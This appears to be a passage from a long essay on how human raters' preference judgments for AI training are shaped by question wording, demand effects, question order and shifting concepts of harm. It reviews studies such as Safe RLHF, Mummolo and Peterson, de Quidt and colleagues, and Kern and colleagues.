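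Dai and colleagues would reply that the helpfulness ranking is only half of the data and that the training process puts the halves back together. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a second model, the cost model, on the harmlessness rankings. A detailed crime plan gets a high reward and a high cost. During training, the assistant tries to maximize, in effect:

reward − λ × cost

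The multiplier λ is a trade-off weight that changes as training goes on. Every so often, the training program compares the average cost of the assistant's recent responses with a threshold that the researchers have chosen, and updates λ:

ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × old λ × (average cost − threshold)

Here α is a small number that controls how fast λ changes. If λ is 1, α is 0.04 and the average cost is 2 above the threshold, λ rises to about 1.08. It keeps rising until the responses are safe enough to bring the average cost below the threshold, then falls, which gives the assistant less reason to refuse everything.

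The threshold needs a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone cannot provide because they determine only the gaps between scores. Dai and colleagues got it from the first stage of the rating, by training the cost model to give positive scores to answers that raters had labelled unsafe and negative scores to those labelled safe. The threshold was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the two later rounds.

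This reply works for the crime plan, because no user receives an answer chosen for helpfulness alone and the developer can see how much each score contributed. It also makes the odd instruction easier to understand. If helpfulness raters had marked the plan down for being dangerous, its harm would have counted in both scores, and nobody could have said afterwards how much weight it had.

The reply has limits, though. Dai and colleagues wanted to keep the cost of every response at or below zero, but they could not guarantee that, so they constrained the average. A few dangerous answers can therefore go unpenalized if many others are very safe. The reply also depends on raters being able to set safety aside when asked, which has to be tested with people.

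More importantly, recombining the parts recovers only what raters judged, and in the Peking scheme they did not judge most questions of fact. Raters considered correctness under harmlessness only where it affected safety, law or morality, and were supposed to ignore it under helpfulness. (The main text of the paper is not quite consistent with this, since it calls a recipe for methamphetamine helpful partly because of its accuracy.) In one example from the raters' guide, the question is what happened on January 6th, and the answer describes an election in Ukraine that did not take place. The guide classes this answer as safe. When two answers were about equally helpful, raters had to favour the more persuasive and credible one. A fluent but false answer on a harmless subject could therefore place high in both rankings, and no choice of λ would correct this.

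A developer who notices the omission can fix it by adding a third question about accuracy. Anthropic's broader wording, "more helpful and honest", covers accuracy from the start but loses some of the separation that named questions are meant to provide.

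## Do raters give the answer they think is wanted?

When a question names the value dimension being tested, the developer knows what a vote was about only if the rater reports her own judgment. Suppose she thinks instructions for picking a lock are harmless, but marks the refusal as less harmful because she believes the developer wants its assistant to refuse. The developer then records her guess about its opinion as her own judgment. This is a demand effect, in which people work out what the researcher wants and change their answers to match.

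The idea goes back to the psychologist Martin Orne, who argued in 1962 that people in experiments try to be "good subjects". They infer the expected result from the recruitment material, the instructions and the researchers' behaviour, then try to produce it. To do so, a person has to form a belief about the study's aim, want to go along with it, and be able to tell which answer would serve it. Many people don't meet all three conditions. Some never wonder about the aim, some don't care or deliberately do the opposite, and some want to help but can't see how.

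A demand effect occurs when a rater guesses at something the developer has not said, so following explicit instructions does not count as one. The Peking raters ranked legal advice above a bare refusal because they were following their guidelines, which were part of the question.

### Telling people the hypothesis

Most of the evidence comes from surveys and economic games, not from comparisons of AI responses. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2019) repeated five experimental designs from political science with more than 12,000 online participants and told some of them, chosen at random, what the researchers expected to find.

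In one design, participants read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support an American attack on it. The researchers varied whether the country was a democracy, which normally lowers support for an attack. If people who know the hypothesis try to confirm it, the difference between the two versions should be larger among them:

demand effect = (difference between versions among people told the hypothesis) − (difference between versions among people told nothing)

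The effect was no larger on average, either in this design or in the other four. Mummolo and Peterson tried both a hint and a full statement of the hypothesis. In one survey they also told some participants to expect an effect in one direction and others to expect the reverse, with a plausible reason for each. None of these methods reliably produced the stated result.

In the design most like a rater's task, participants saw two news items, each with a headline and a source such as Fox News or MSNBC, and chose which one they would rather read. Some participants learned that the researchers expected people to pick sources friendly to their own party. These participants did not pick such sources more often than the others did. In one survey they seemed to pick them slightly less often, but the next survey did not repeat that result.

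To check whether participants were willing to help but didn't know how, the researchers offered some of them an extra 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the money increased the effect by 14 percentage points in the nuclear weapons experiment and by a borderline 5 points in an experiment about welfare. It made no detectable difference among people recruited through the survey company Qualtrics. So at least some people can give the wanted answer when they have a reason to.

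In *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention*, Gaurav Sood offers a less reassuring explanation for the null result. After each experiment, Mummolo and Peterson had asked participants to pick its hypothesis from a list of six or seven. About a third of participants given no information chose correctly. Stating the hypothesis in full raised that share by only 14 to 19 percentage points in the first survey, and in the Qualtrics samples the increase was mostly between 0 and 10 points. Some of the correct answers must also have been lucky guesses.

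An average can hide a large effect on a few people. If 15 people in 100 learn a study's purpose only because a statement tells them, and this shifts their answers by 20 points, the average moves by only 3 points. Mummolo and Peterson looked for such an effect among participants who had correctly guessed the hypothesis of an earlier experiment. In the next experiment, the effect was about 6 points larger for these participants than for the others, with a standard error of 4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. This is not a strong test either, because people who guessed one hypothesis were only a little more likely to guess the next.

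Sood accepts that the experiments answer a reasonable question, whether a clear but not very strong cue matters in an ordinary online survey. But a paid rater may study the guidelines, pass a test on them and then apply them to hundreds of pairs, so she is much more likely than a survey respondent to absorb whatever her instructions imply. His objection is therefore stronger against applying these results to raters than against the original conclusion about surveys.

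A newer experiment partly answers this objection. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) told a random selection of 2,254 participants the hypothesis of the study they were in. The tasks were dividing money with another person, judging a moral dilemma, and an exercise meant to change attitudes towards a group. The information changed what participants believed the hypothesis was, but Woodley and colleagues found no evidence that it changed their choices, judgments or attitudes. The moral dilemma is probably the closest of the three tasks to a judgment about harm, so the lack of a detected effect there is mildly reassuring.

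### Asking for a favour

Researchers can also apply more pressure and measure how much people's behavior changes. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) did this with about 19,000 online participants and 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money, taking risks and doing tedious work for pay. In the weak version, they told some participants that they expected people to do more than they normally would, such as give more or work harder, and told others that they expected less. In the strong version, they made it a request, telling participants "You will do us a favor if you" do more, or less, than normal.

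If people tend to comply, and if their own guesses about what the researchers want would influence them less than being told, then their natural behaviour lies somewhere between that of the group pushed up and that of the group pushed down. With the weak wording, the two groups differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, ranging from almost nothing to 0.29 depending on the task. With the strong wording, the average was 0.6 and the range was 0.23 to 1.06. De Quidt and colleagues estimated that, in the work task, pleasing the experimenter was worth as much to participants as a 20% rise in pay.

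If two responses would otherwise split raters evenly, a gap of 0.13 standard deviations is 6.5 percentage points, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no choice at 50% is 0.5. Raters pushed toward the refusal would choose it about 53% of the time, and raters pushed away from it about 47%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, either push would give the reward model a score gap of 0.13 between responses that should score the same. The strong wording would move the vote to 65% or 35%, a score gap of about 0.6. These are rough translations from tasks very different from rating, but they suggest that a mild hint would do little harm to any single pair and that an outright request could do much more.

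*The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the strong wording could hide well-known results. The researchers did what a dishonest researcher might do to make a real difference disappear, asking one group for higher answers and the other for lower ones, but they failed. In one task, students could buy a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning $10, worth $1 on average. People usually overpay for such tickets, and students who had been asked, as a favour, to offer less than normal still offered about $1.74.

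The exception matters more for preference data. In the larger online samples, opposite requests could create a difference where there was none. A small effect that is easy to miss among a few hundred people can be easily detected among many thousands, and reward models learn from many thousands of votes. If two kinds of response are equally good but raters lean slightly towards the kind they think the developer likes, collecting more votes will reinforce a preference in the model that the raters don't hold.

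*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* reports a larger average effect than Mummolo and Peterson found. It combines 252 results from 52 studies that manipulated what participants were told about the study's aim. On average, this information moved answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations. The spread matters more than the average here, because the estimated range for a new result runs from 0.89 standard deviations towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it. Some groups evidently do the opposite of what they think the researcher wants, or overcorrect when trying not to be influenced.

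In their review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) judge that the potential impact of these effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. That seems right for experiments in economics, but raters often work under conditions that good experimental design is meant to avoid.

### Why raters may be easier to sway

Experimenters commonly hide the hypothesis by showing each person only one version of the task. They also keep answers anonymous and make payment depend on people's choices. A rater, by contrast, sees both responses side by side, in many similar pairs. Someone at the company may check her answers, and there is usually no independent right answer that could be used to reward her for honesty.

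A rater also has less to work out than a survey respondent. A participant who reads that a country is a democracy doesn't know that others read a different version, so even if she wants to help, she first has to guess how the experiment is designed. A rater who suspects that refusals are wanted only has to click on the refusal. The null result for the news items is therefore the most relevant part of Mummolo and Peterson's work, because those participants also only had to pick one of two options.

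People can learn to give the kind of answer a developer wants. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had participants compare short routes driven by a vehicle that loses a point for each move and gains points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. They trained some participants to prefer the route that scored more points along the way, and others to prefer the route with better decisions, even if those decisions hadn't yet earned points. Participants' choices came to follow the rule they were taught closely. Changing only the wording of the question had a less consistent effect. When trained participants had to apply their rule to a new task, those trained in one of the two rules did not follow it at all, perhaps because the training had tired them out.

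Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this openly and see it as a way to improve the data, since training works better when raters choose in the way the formula assumes. It is not a demand effect in Orne's sense, but it shows that a trained rater could probably give the answer she thinks is wanted. Whether she does would then depend on what she believes the aim is and on her motives.

Survey respondents have little to gain or lose by their answers. Mechanical Turk workers do worry that a client will reject their work, which is partly why Mummolo and Peterson chose them, but they showed no demand effect until they were offered the bonus. Unlike ordinary pay, the bonus depended on which answer they gave. A rater whose batch passes only if it matches the research team's judgments, as at Peking University, is in much the same position. If she disagrees with the team about lock-picking, she has a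 financial reason to vote as she thinks they would. The 14-point shift is therefore probably a better guide to her behaviour than the null results, though it comes from a single experiment and did not appear in every sample.

The two questions might differ in what they lead her to believe about the aim. "Which response is less harmful?" contains no hypothesis and doesn't favour the refusal. A rater could reasonably answer that both are harmless and pick the more useful one. But the word "harmful" suggests a safety project, and someone who has read about AI companies may guess that the people running it want refusals. That guess is easier to make if most of the pairs she sees set a refusal against a full answer.

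Asking raters only which response is better overall does not stop them from guessing what answer is wanted. A rater who has to decide for herself what "better" means, and who wants her work accepted, has reason to wonder what the company has in mind. She may settle on longer answers, politer ones or refusals, and the developer won't know which. If the question names a dimension, the developer can at least predict the direction of the bias and write an instruction against it, for instance that refusing a harmless request earns no credit. None of the experiments compared demand effects under the two questions, so the objection that naming a dimension invites them is plausible but untested.

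### Knowing that the answers train an AI

A rater may also change her answers to shape the AI rather than to please the developer. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool have studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, but people often reject low offers that seem unfair.

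In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people play 24 rounds of the ultimatum game as the responder. The offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10, and half supposedly came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told about half of the participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and reminded them in every round with a picture of a webcam and a line of text. These participants rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group did, but treated the fairer offers much the same.

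The participants may have rejected unfair offers only to get better offers themselves later. A second experiment, with more than 300 people, therefore included a group who were told that only other participants would face the AI. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group did, and about as many as the people who expected to face the AI themselves. Both groups even rejected more $4 offers than the control group did.

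The published test statistics imply that training an AI changed people's acceptance of unfair offers by roughly 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and by 0.6 to 0.7 in the second. These effects look larger than they would for single choices because each participant's rate is an average over many rounds. Even so, telling people where their answers would go, without hinting at which answer was wanted, seems to have affected their choices more than the weak wording of de Quidt and colleagues, which told participants the expected answer.

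*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported the same shift across five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants. The researchers also invited people back to play again and told them that no AI would learn from their choices this time. Those who had trained an AI before still rejected unfair offers at a higher rate. If raters behave the same way, a developer can't get their everyday preferences back just by telling them that the next batch is not for training.

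Why people do this is less clear. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2024), Kool says the team had not asked participants about their motives. He suggests that the situation may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought about the future. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports a later experiment that fits this reading. Participants trained an AI that would respond to offers, in some cases including their own offers in a later session. A participant who wanted money should have accepted low offers, which would have paid her immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from her later, but participants rejected them anyway.

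The 2023 results have other possible explanations. The webcam picture appeared only to people training an AI and may have made them feel watched. They may also have guessed that the researchers were interested in fairness, which would make the result partly a demand effect after all. The researchers had not told them how the AI would learn, so their behaviour depended on how they imagined it would. Treiman and her colleagues expect that people who knew the AI was trying to maximize its own winnings would become harsher still.

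Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that annotators adjust their judgments when they think they are shaping a learning system. That goes a little too far, because the participants were bargaining over small sums, not annotating. Fairness in a $10 split is also a much simpler standard than the quality of an answer about painkillers. But the basic worry still applies to raters, who may prefer a more cautious answer than they would want for themselves, just as the Arena visitor votes for the assistant that everybody ought to have.

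This effect is a bias if the developer wants to predict which answer users will like. But if the developer is deciding how an assistant ought to behave towards everyone, the rater's second thoughts may be worth more than her first reaction. Either way, the effect is not a clear reason to ask the overall question, because professional raters generally know they are training an AI whichever question they answer. It is a stronger reason to be careful about applying results from volunteers who thought they were just giving opinions.

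A developer could measure the demand effect in her own data with the method of de Quidt and colleagues. Using pairs like the lock-picking one, she would tell one group of raters that the team expects them to choose refusals more often than they normally would. She would tell a second group the reverse and a third group nothing. If refusals won 56% of votes in the first group and 52% in the second, guesses about the team's wishes could hardly explain a result of 70% on similar pairs. Running the same test with the overall question would show which question leaves raters more open to suggestion. Given Sood's objection, she would need to check that raters had taken in the statement. As a commentary on the World Bank's blog notes about this kind of test, a large gap would be harder to interpret than a small one, because raters told nothing about the team's expectations might not have been influenced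 at all.

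## Does naming a quality change what raters notice?

Naming a quality may change a rater's answer even if she isn't trying to please anyone. Suppose one of two responses gives a painkiller dose and is clear and friendly but wrong about the daily maximum. A rater asked which response is better overall may never check the number. If she is asked which is safer, she has a reason to check it and may change her vote, even though nobody has hinted at an answer.

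This is a question-context effect, a change in answers caused by the wording, order or grouping of questions. It can improve the data rather than bias it, as when the rater catches the wrong dose. But the same question might make another rater so alert to danger that she marks down a good explanation, and the developer would see only the votes, not the reasons behind them.

### Questions and primes

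Psychologists have made much bolder claims about "priming". In a behavioural priming experiment, researchers expose people to a word, picture or task unrelated to a later question, and test whether it changes what they then think or do. Several well-known results of this kind have disappeared in larger samples. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* describes an attempt to repeat 13 psychological effects with 6,344 participants. Ten held up consistently, but the two in which exposure to a flag or to money was supposed to shift people's political attitudes did not.

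Klein and colleagues (2018) got similar results with two other primes in *Many Labs 2*. In one of the original experiments, 27 people copied out a story by hand about either helping or sabotaging a co-worker, and those who copied the sabotage story found cleaning products more desirable. When the experiment was repeated with 7,001 people, both groups rated the products 3.95 out of 7 on average. In the other experiment, people who unscrambled sentences about heat were no more concerned about global warming than people who unscrambled sentences about cold.

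These failures are weak evidence against question-context effects. A sentence about heat can affect opinions on the climate only by loose association, whereas a rater asked "Which response is safer?" knows what to judge. Still, some question-context effects have also failed to replicate, so each needs its own evidence.

### The same objects, a different question

One wording effect that did hold up comes from a task similar to the rater's. Klein and colleagues had 7,396 people match target drawings, such as flowers, to one of two groups. All the flowers in one group shared a single feature with the target, such as stem length. Those in the other group resembled the target more overall, but no one feature was common to all of them. Participants went by the single feature 64% of the time when asked which group the target "belongs to", compared with 44% when asked which group it was "more similar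 to".

The difference is 0.86 standard deviations, larger than the average effect de Quidt and colleagues got by asking people outright, as a favour, to change their behaviour. Neither question mentioned stems or hinted at a correct answer. But participants could see the whole flower in either case, so the wording may have changed how much the stem counted without changing whether they noticed it. That distinction hardly matters for flowers, but it does for a long answer about painkillers, because a rater who never notices the wrong number can't give it any weight.

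An earlier study had found another effect of wording, that people look for merits when they choose and for faults when they reject. Klein and colleagues tested this by giving 7,901 participants an imaginary custody case in which one parent had stronger good and bad points and the other was average. Of those asked to award custody, 45.5% gave it to the more extreme parent. Of those asked to deny custody to one parent, 47.6% denied it to the extreme parent, so the other 52.4% left that parent with custody. Asking people to reject therefore helped the parent with the serious faults by about seven points, the opposite of what the theory predicted. Anthropic's red-teaming raters picked the more harmful response, and this result gives no reason to think that they paid more attention to faults than they would have if they had picked the less harmful one.

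Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the wording of comparisons meant for training a reward model, although their participants compared paths on a grid, not text. In one experiment, only the question differed between three groups of nine people: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about immediate outcomes moved choices slightly but significantly towards the path that had scored more points so far. The question about decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because people asked which path they preferred already tended to judge by the quality of the decisions.

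The researchers then added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place on the grid, and ran the experiment with ten people per question. They hoped that the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" would draw attention to where the vehicle ended up as well as to its points. Choices moved that way, but not significantly. They moved significantly towards the quality of the decisions, a standard the researchers had not intended.

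These groups were very small. The statistical tests also compared individual judgments, many from the same person, so they probably make the results look more certain than they are. The unintended shift is still a useful warning that a developer who words a question to bring out one quality may bring out another.

### Features and verdicts

Researchers can name a quality and ask raters whether it is present or whether it is acceptable. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of question. They invented four rules, covering clothes at work or school, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

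One group of Mechanical Turk workers reported whether each feature was present in an item, without seeing the rule. If a worker reported any banned feature, the researchers counted the item as a violation. A second group read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their decision. Each rule had 2,000 items, and twenty people did each task for every item.

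The reports of features implied more violations than people found when they judged directly, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. It was widest on doubtful cases. Among the meals that people disagreed about most, 63% received significantly different judgments from the two groups.

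Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give an item the benefit of the doubt when they have to declare a violation, because a wrong verdict is more likely to hurt someone than a wrong description. That is plausible, but some of the gap may arise because workers who report on several features have more chances to make a mistake than those who answer a single question about the rule. If a worker wrongly reports each of three features 10% of the time, and her errors are independent, she will report at least one of them in about 27% of harmless items.

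The workers who judged violations also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often than the other group did, which counting can't explain. The question format might explain it, because these workers selected features from a list while the other group answered yes or no to each, and people may select fewer items from a list than they would confirm one by one.

The counting problem also applies to the safety labels of Ji and colleagues, since an exchange had to pass all 14 harm categories to be labeled safe. If a rater wrongly saw a risk in each category 2% of the time, again independently, she would mark about a quarter of safe exchanges as unsafe. Those raters knew they were judging safety, so they may also have given exchanges the benefit of the doubt. The two tendencies would partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much.

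A third group in Balagopalan's experiment reported features after learning what the reports were for, such as deciding whether clothes would suit an office or school. For meals and dogs, this disclosure made no significant difference on average to the features they reported. In all four settings, people who knew the purpose still gave significantly different answers from people who judged violations directly. In these tasks, at least, having to reach a verdict affected people's answers in a way that knowing the purpose did not.

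The difference carried over to AI models. Balagopalan and colleagues trained some models on reports of features and others on direct judgments, then tested both on direct judgments of new items. The models trained on features were less accurate and found too many violations. Their accuracy fell by about as much as it would from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels. This counts as a loss only if direct judgments are the right standard, which is reasonable when a developer wants a model to decide as people would. If she wants to know whether a response contains a dose above the legal maximum, asking about the feature is better.

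### When one question follows another

So far, each person has answered one kind of question. Many raters answer several about the same pair, and an earlier question may then affect a later answer. The classic evidence concerns happiness. Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988), in *Priming and communication*, asked American students how often they went out on dates and how happy they were with life in general. Schwarz and Strack (1988), in *Evaluating one's life*, give the correlations between the two answers, with 60 students in each group:

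| Order of questions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Happiness first, then dating | −0.12 |
| Dating first, then happiness | 0.66 |
| Dating first, after an introduction that presented both questions together | 0.15 |

Schwarz and Strack explain the jump to 0.66 by saying that students who had just counted their dates were thinking of dating. People can't review their whole lives in the minute or less they spend on a survey question, so they use whatever comes to mind.

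In the introduction, the researchers told students that they wanted to learn about two areas of life that might matter for well-being. Dating was presumably just as fresh in the students' minds, but the correlation almost vanished. Schwarz and Strack attribute this to a rule of conversation that people shouldn't repeat what they have just said. If a friend asks "How is your wife?" and then "How is your family?", you take the second question to be about the rest of the family. Students who saw the two questions as belonging together seem to have left dating out of their answer about happiness.

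This explanation supports two opposite predictions about raters. A rater who has just chosen the less harmful response might give harmlessness extra weight in her overall vote. Or she might think she has already dealt with harmlessness and judge the pair on everything else. Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991), in *Assimilation and contrast effects in part-whole question sequences*, argued that when several specific questions come first, people take the general question as a request to summarize their earlier answers. On that view, a rater who has judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness would base her overall vote on those three and overlook tone.

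The evidence for this is weaker than its fame suggests. Schwarz and colleagues reported that satisfaction with a relationship and satisfaction with life had a correlation of 0.67 when the relationship question came first and 0.32 when it came second. Klein and colleagues repeated the comparison with 7,460 people and found 0.38 and 0.44, a small difference in the opposite direction. Among the 470 people who answered these questions before anything else, the correlation was 0.41 in both orders, so the different result is probably not due to the other tasks that most participants had already completed.

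Other research points to small effects. A 2005 meta-analysis by Schimmack and Oishi, cited in a post on the psychology blog Replication Index, found that earlier questions had only a small and inconsistent influence on reports of well-being. *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments* describes a survey that asked people about their satisfaction more than once in the same interview. The topics discussed in between made little difference to their answers.

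These results are strong evidence against an effect as large as the one in the dating experiment, at least for questions about life satisfaction. They don't rule out larger effects on comparisons of AI responses. Most people already know how they feel about their relationship and their life and may not need a reminder, whereas a rater has only just read the two responses and has no settled opinion of them. Klein and colleagues also changed only the order of the questions, so they did not test the effect of the introduction.

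### Two labels in five arrangements

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested the arrangement of questions in a task much closer to rating. They recruited 917 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They gave every annotator the same definitions and examples of both, but randomly assigned each annotator to one of five arrangements. They collected three sets of labels for each tweet in each arrangement.

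| Arrangement | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

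Annotators chose each label least often when both appeared on one screen. They could select both, but some may have selected one and moved on. Seeing the labels together may also have made annotators focus on how they differed. The definitions probably encouraged this by describing offensive language as falling short of hate speech, though the instructions also included an example of a tweet that was both. Kern and colleagues could not separate these explanations, partly because the hate-speech button always came first on that screen.

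The order of the labels seemed to matter less when annotators finished each tweet before moving to the next than when they went through all their tweets twice. Annotators who finished each tweet before moving on labelled tweets as hate speech 1.4 points more often when the hate speech screen came first. Kern and colleagues report this difference as clearly significant, but a rough calculation puts it at only about two standard errors, even before allowing for each annotator labelling up to 50 tweets. Annotators who went through their tweets twice labelled them as offensive 4.6 points less often in the second pass than in the first, possibly because they were tired or bored by then.

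An earlier experiment on the same kind of task, by Beck and colleagues (2022), found a larger effect of order. Kern and colleagues report that annotators in that experiment labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Order made little difference to offensive-language labels, which annotators gave to 33.8% of tweets when that question came first and 35.4% when it came second. With both questions on one screen, the shares were 41.3% for hate speech and 40.0% for offensive language. The single screen produced the most offensive-language labels in the earlier experiment and the fewest in the later one. The arrangement of the questions seems to affect the labels, but not in a way that a developer could predict and correct for.

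Kern and colleagues also compared the majority label for each tweet across arrangements. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.63 and 0.74 for offensive language and between 0.48 and 0.60 for hate speech. The arrangements are not the only reason these figures look low. Two groups of three people would disagree about many tweets even if they saw identical screens, and the study can't measure how much because it had only one group per arrangement.

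To test whether these differences affected AI models, the researchers trained versions of BERT, a language model often used to classify text, on the labels from each arrangement. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with a label and its accuracy on tweets without it. On test labels from all five arrangements, the offensive language models scored 77.2% when trained on labels from the single screen and 79.2% to 80.2% when trained on labels from the others. The hate speech models scored 68.1% to 70.4%, and the lowest score did not come from the single screen.

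Models trained on the single-screen labels were the worst at predicting offensive language, even when tested on new single-screen labels. If annotators using the single screen had applied a different but consistent standard, those models should have predicted these labels best. The result suggests that the single screen made the labels noisier, perhaps because annotators skipped the second box, more than it changed the standard.

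None of the five arrangements was clearly the best, and Kern and colleagues advise using several in the same project. The experiment is good evidence about how to ask for two judgments, but it can't show what naming a quality does, since every annotator knew about both qualities from the start. The annotators also labelled single tweets, whereas in a comparison a general reluctance to tick boxes would not favour either response.

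### What else the rater has just seen

Raters' understanding of a named quality can also shift during a long job, even if the question stays the same. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed participants 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Participants who kept seeing the same mix did not.

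The shift persisted when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, and paid them for it. When blue dots became more common, the shift reversed. In a task closer to a safety judgment, Levari and colleagues asked people to approve or reject 240 proposals for scientific studies. As unethical proposals became rarer, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

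Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast this result with a large body of research, mostly on visual search, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. A rater who rarely sees a dangerous response might therefore start objecting to harmless ones or overlook a dangerous one when it appears.

A shift in a rater's idea of harm should affect comparisons somewhat less than labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", because a rater can pick the less harmful of two responses without deciding where harm begins. Dai and colleagues used labels of that kind to set the zero point of their cost model. If a developer collects new labels after each round of training, and the assistant gets safer each time, raters may gradually widen their idea of "unsafe". That would move the zero point and make the assistant more cautious than anyone intended. A developer could check for this by mixing some of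 the first month's items into every later batch.

The information around a question can also change how people answer it. Roush and Sood (2026), in *An Unclear Gap*, showed Americans the same small falls in unemployment (5.0% to 4.8%) and inflation (2.1% to 1.9%) and asked whether things had got better, stayed about the same or got worse. Some participants read about President Obama's last year in office, and others about a year when Republicans controlled Congress. In a survey of 1,425 Democrats and Republicans, 61.9% said unemployment had got better when the question mentioned their own side, compared with 46.0% when it mentioned the other side. For inflation, the figures were 48.3% and 39.1%. A second survey, of 624 people, found a similar gap for inflation and a smaller, uncertain one for unemployment.

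All participants had the same numbers, but "better" left room for interpretation, as "helpful" and "harmful" do. Roush and Sood can't tell whether participants saw the figures differently or just answered in support of their party, which would be closer to a demand effect. They also changed more than the party, since a president and a legislature differ in other ways. The closest equivalent for a rater would be learning which company's model wrote a response, so the experiment mainly adds to the medical evidence for hiding that information and has little bearing on whether to name a quality.

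### Naming one quality and asking about several

The evidence about naming a quality comes from the sorting task, the paths on a grid and the invented rules. In each, people answered different questions about the same things, and the wording sometimes changed which features decided their answers. The surveys about dating and relationships and the experiment with tweets concern the effects of asking several questions in a row or on one screen. A rater who answers one named question about each pair avoids those effects.

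Question order is a bigger problem for datasets such as MultiPref, in which the same rater gives an overall preference and judges separate qualities, because it could distort the overall votes as well as the votes on named qualities. A developer who wants both could ask for the overall preference first, before any named quality directs the rater's attention. But after the first few pairs, the rater will know which questions are coming. It is safer to give the questions to different raters, which also prevents a halo effect from one answer to the next.

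None of these studies measured what people noticed. A developer could measure it by planting a wrong dose in some of the painkiller answers and randomly assigning raters to the overall question or the question about safety. After the last vote, she would show every rater one of the pairs again for a normal reading time, hide the responses, and ask whether either had contained a mistake. If the raters who judged safety remembered the wrong dose more often, naming safety had helped them notice it. If both groups remembered it equally well but voted differently, they had noticed the same mistake but weighed it differently.

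## Can raters judge one quality apart from the others?

A rater asked which of two answers about painkillers is safer has to notice the wrong dose, interpret "safer" as the developer meant it, and keep an answer's clear and friendly tone from affecting her judgment. Even a careful and honest rater can fail at the last two.

### One word, several meanings

Suppose a user writes that she has just lost her job and asks what to do. One response explains which benefits she can claim, another consoles her, and a third lists things to do tomorrow morning. A rater could reasonably call any of them the most helpful. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. These raters would choose different responses even if they agreed on which was kindest and which was most practical.

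The usual checks on raters don't catch differences in how they read a criterion. If the developer shows the same responses again a week later, a rater who reads "helpful" as "supportive" will pick the consoling one again, and her consistency will make her look like one of the best raters on the project. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understand a criterion, or looking for items on which groups of raters who usually agree give different judgments. If people want different things from an assistant, the developer might build it to adapt to them, but if they only read a word differently, the developer should rewrite the question.

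Asking raters which response is better overall doesn't avoid the problem, because "better" has at least as many meanings as "helpful". But a developer relies on one particular meaning only if they record the votes as judgments of "helpfulness". Ghafouri and colleagues don't measure how often raters' meanings differ, and the best evidence that they do differ is still the disagreement over "harmless" in the early trial at Peking University.

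### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues measure how often people contradict themselves. They sort answers into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real preference and responds because the task requires it. A constructed preference is one the rater puts together on the spot from whatever stands out, so it might differ on another day. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing task or a rater who didn't read the response. A genuine preference reflects something the rater values and stays fairly stable over time and across wordings.

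To illustrate the types, the researchers used PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies out of 100. They found 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart:

| Type | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
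| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 |

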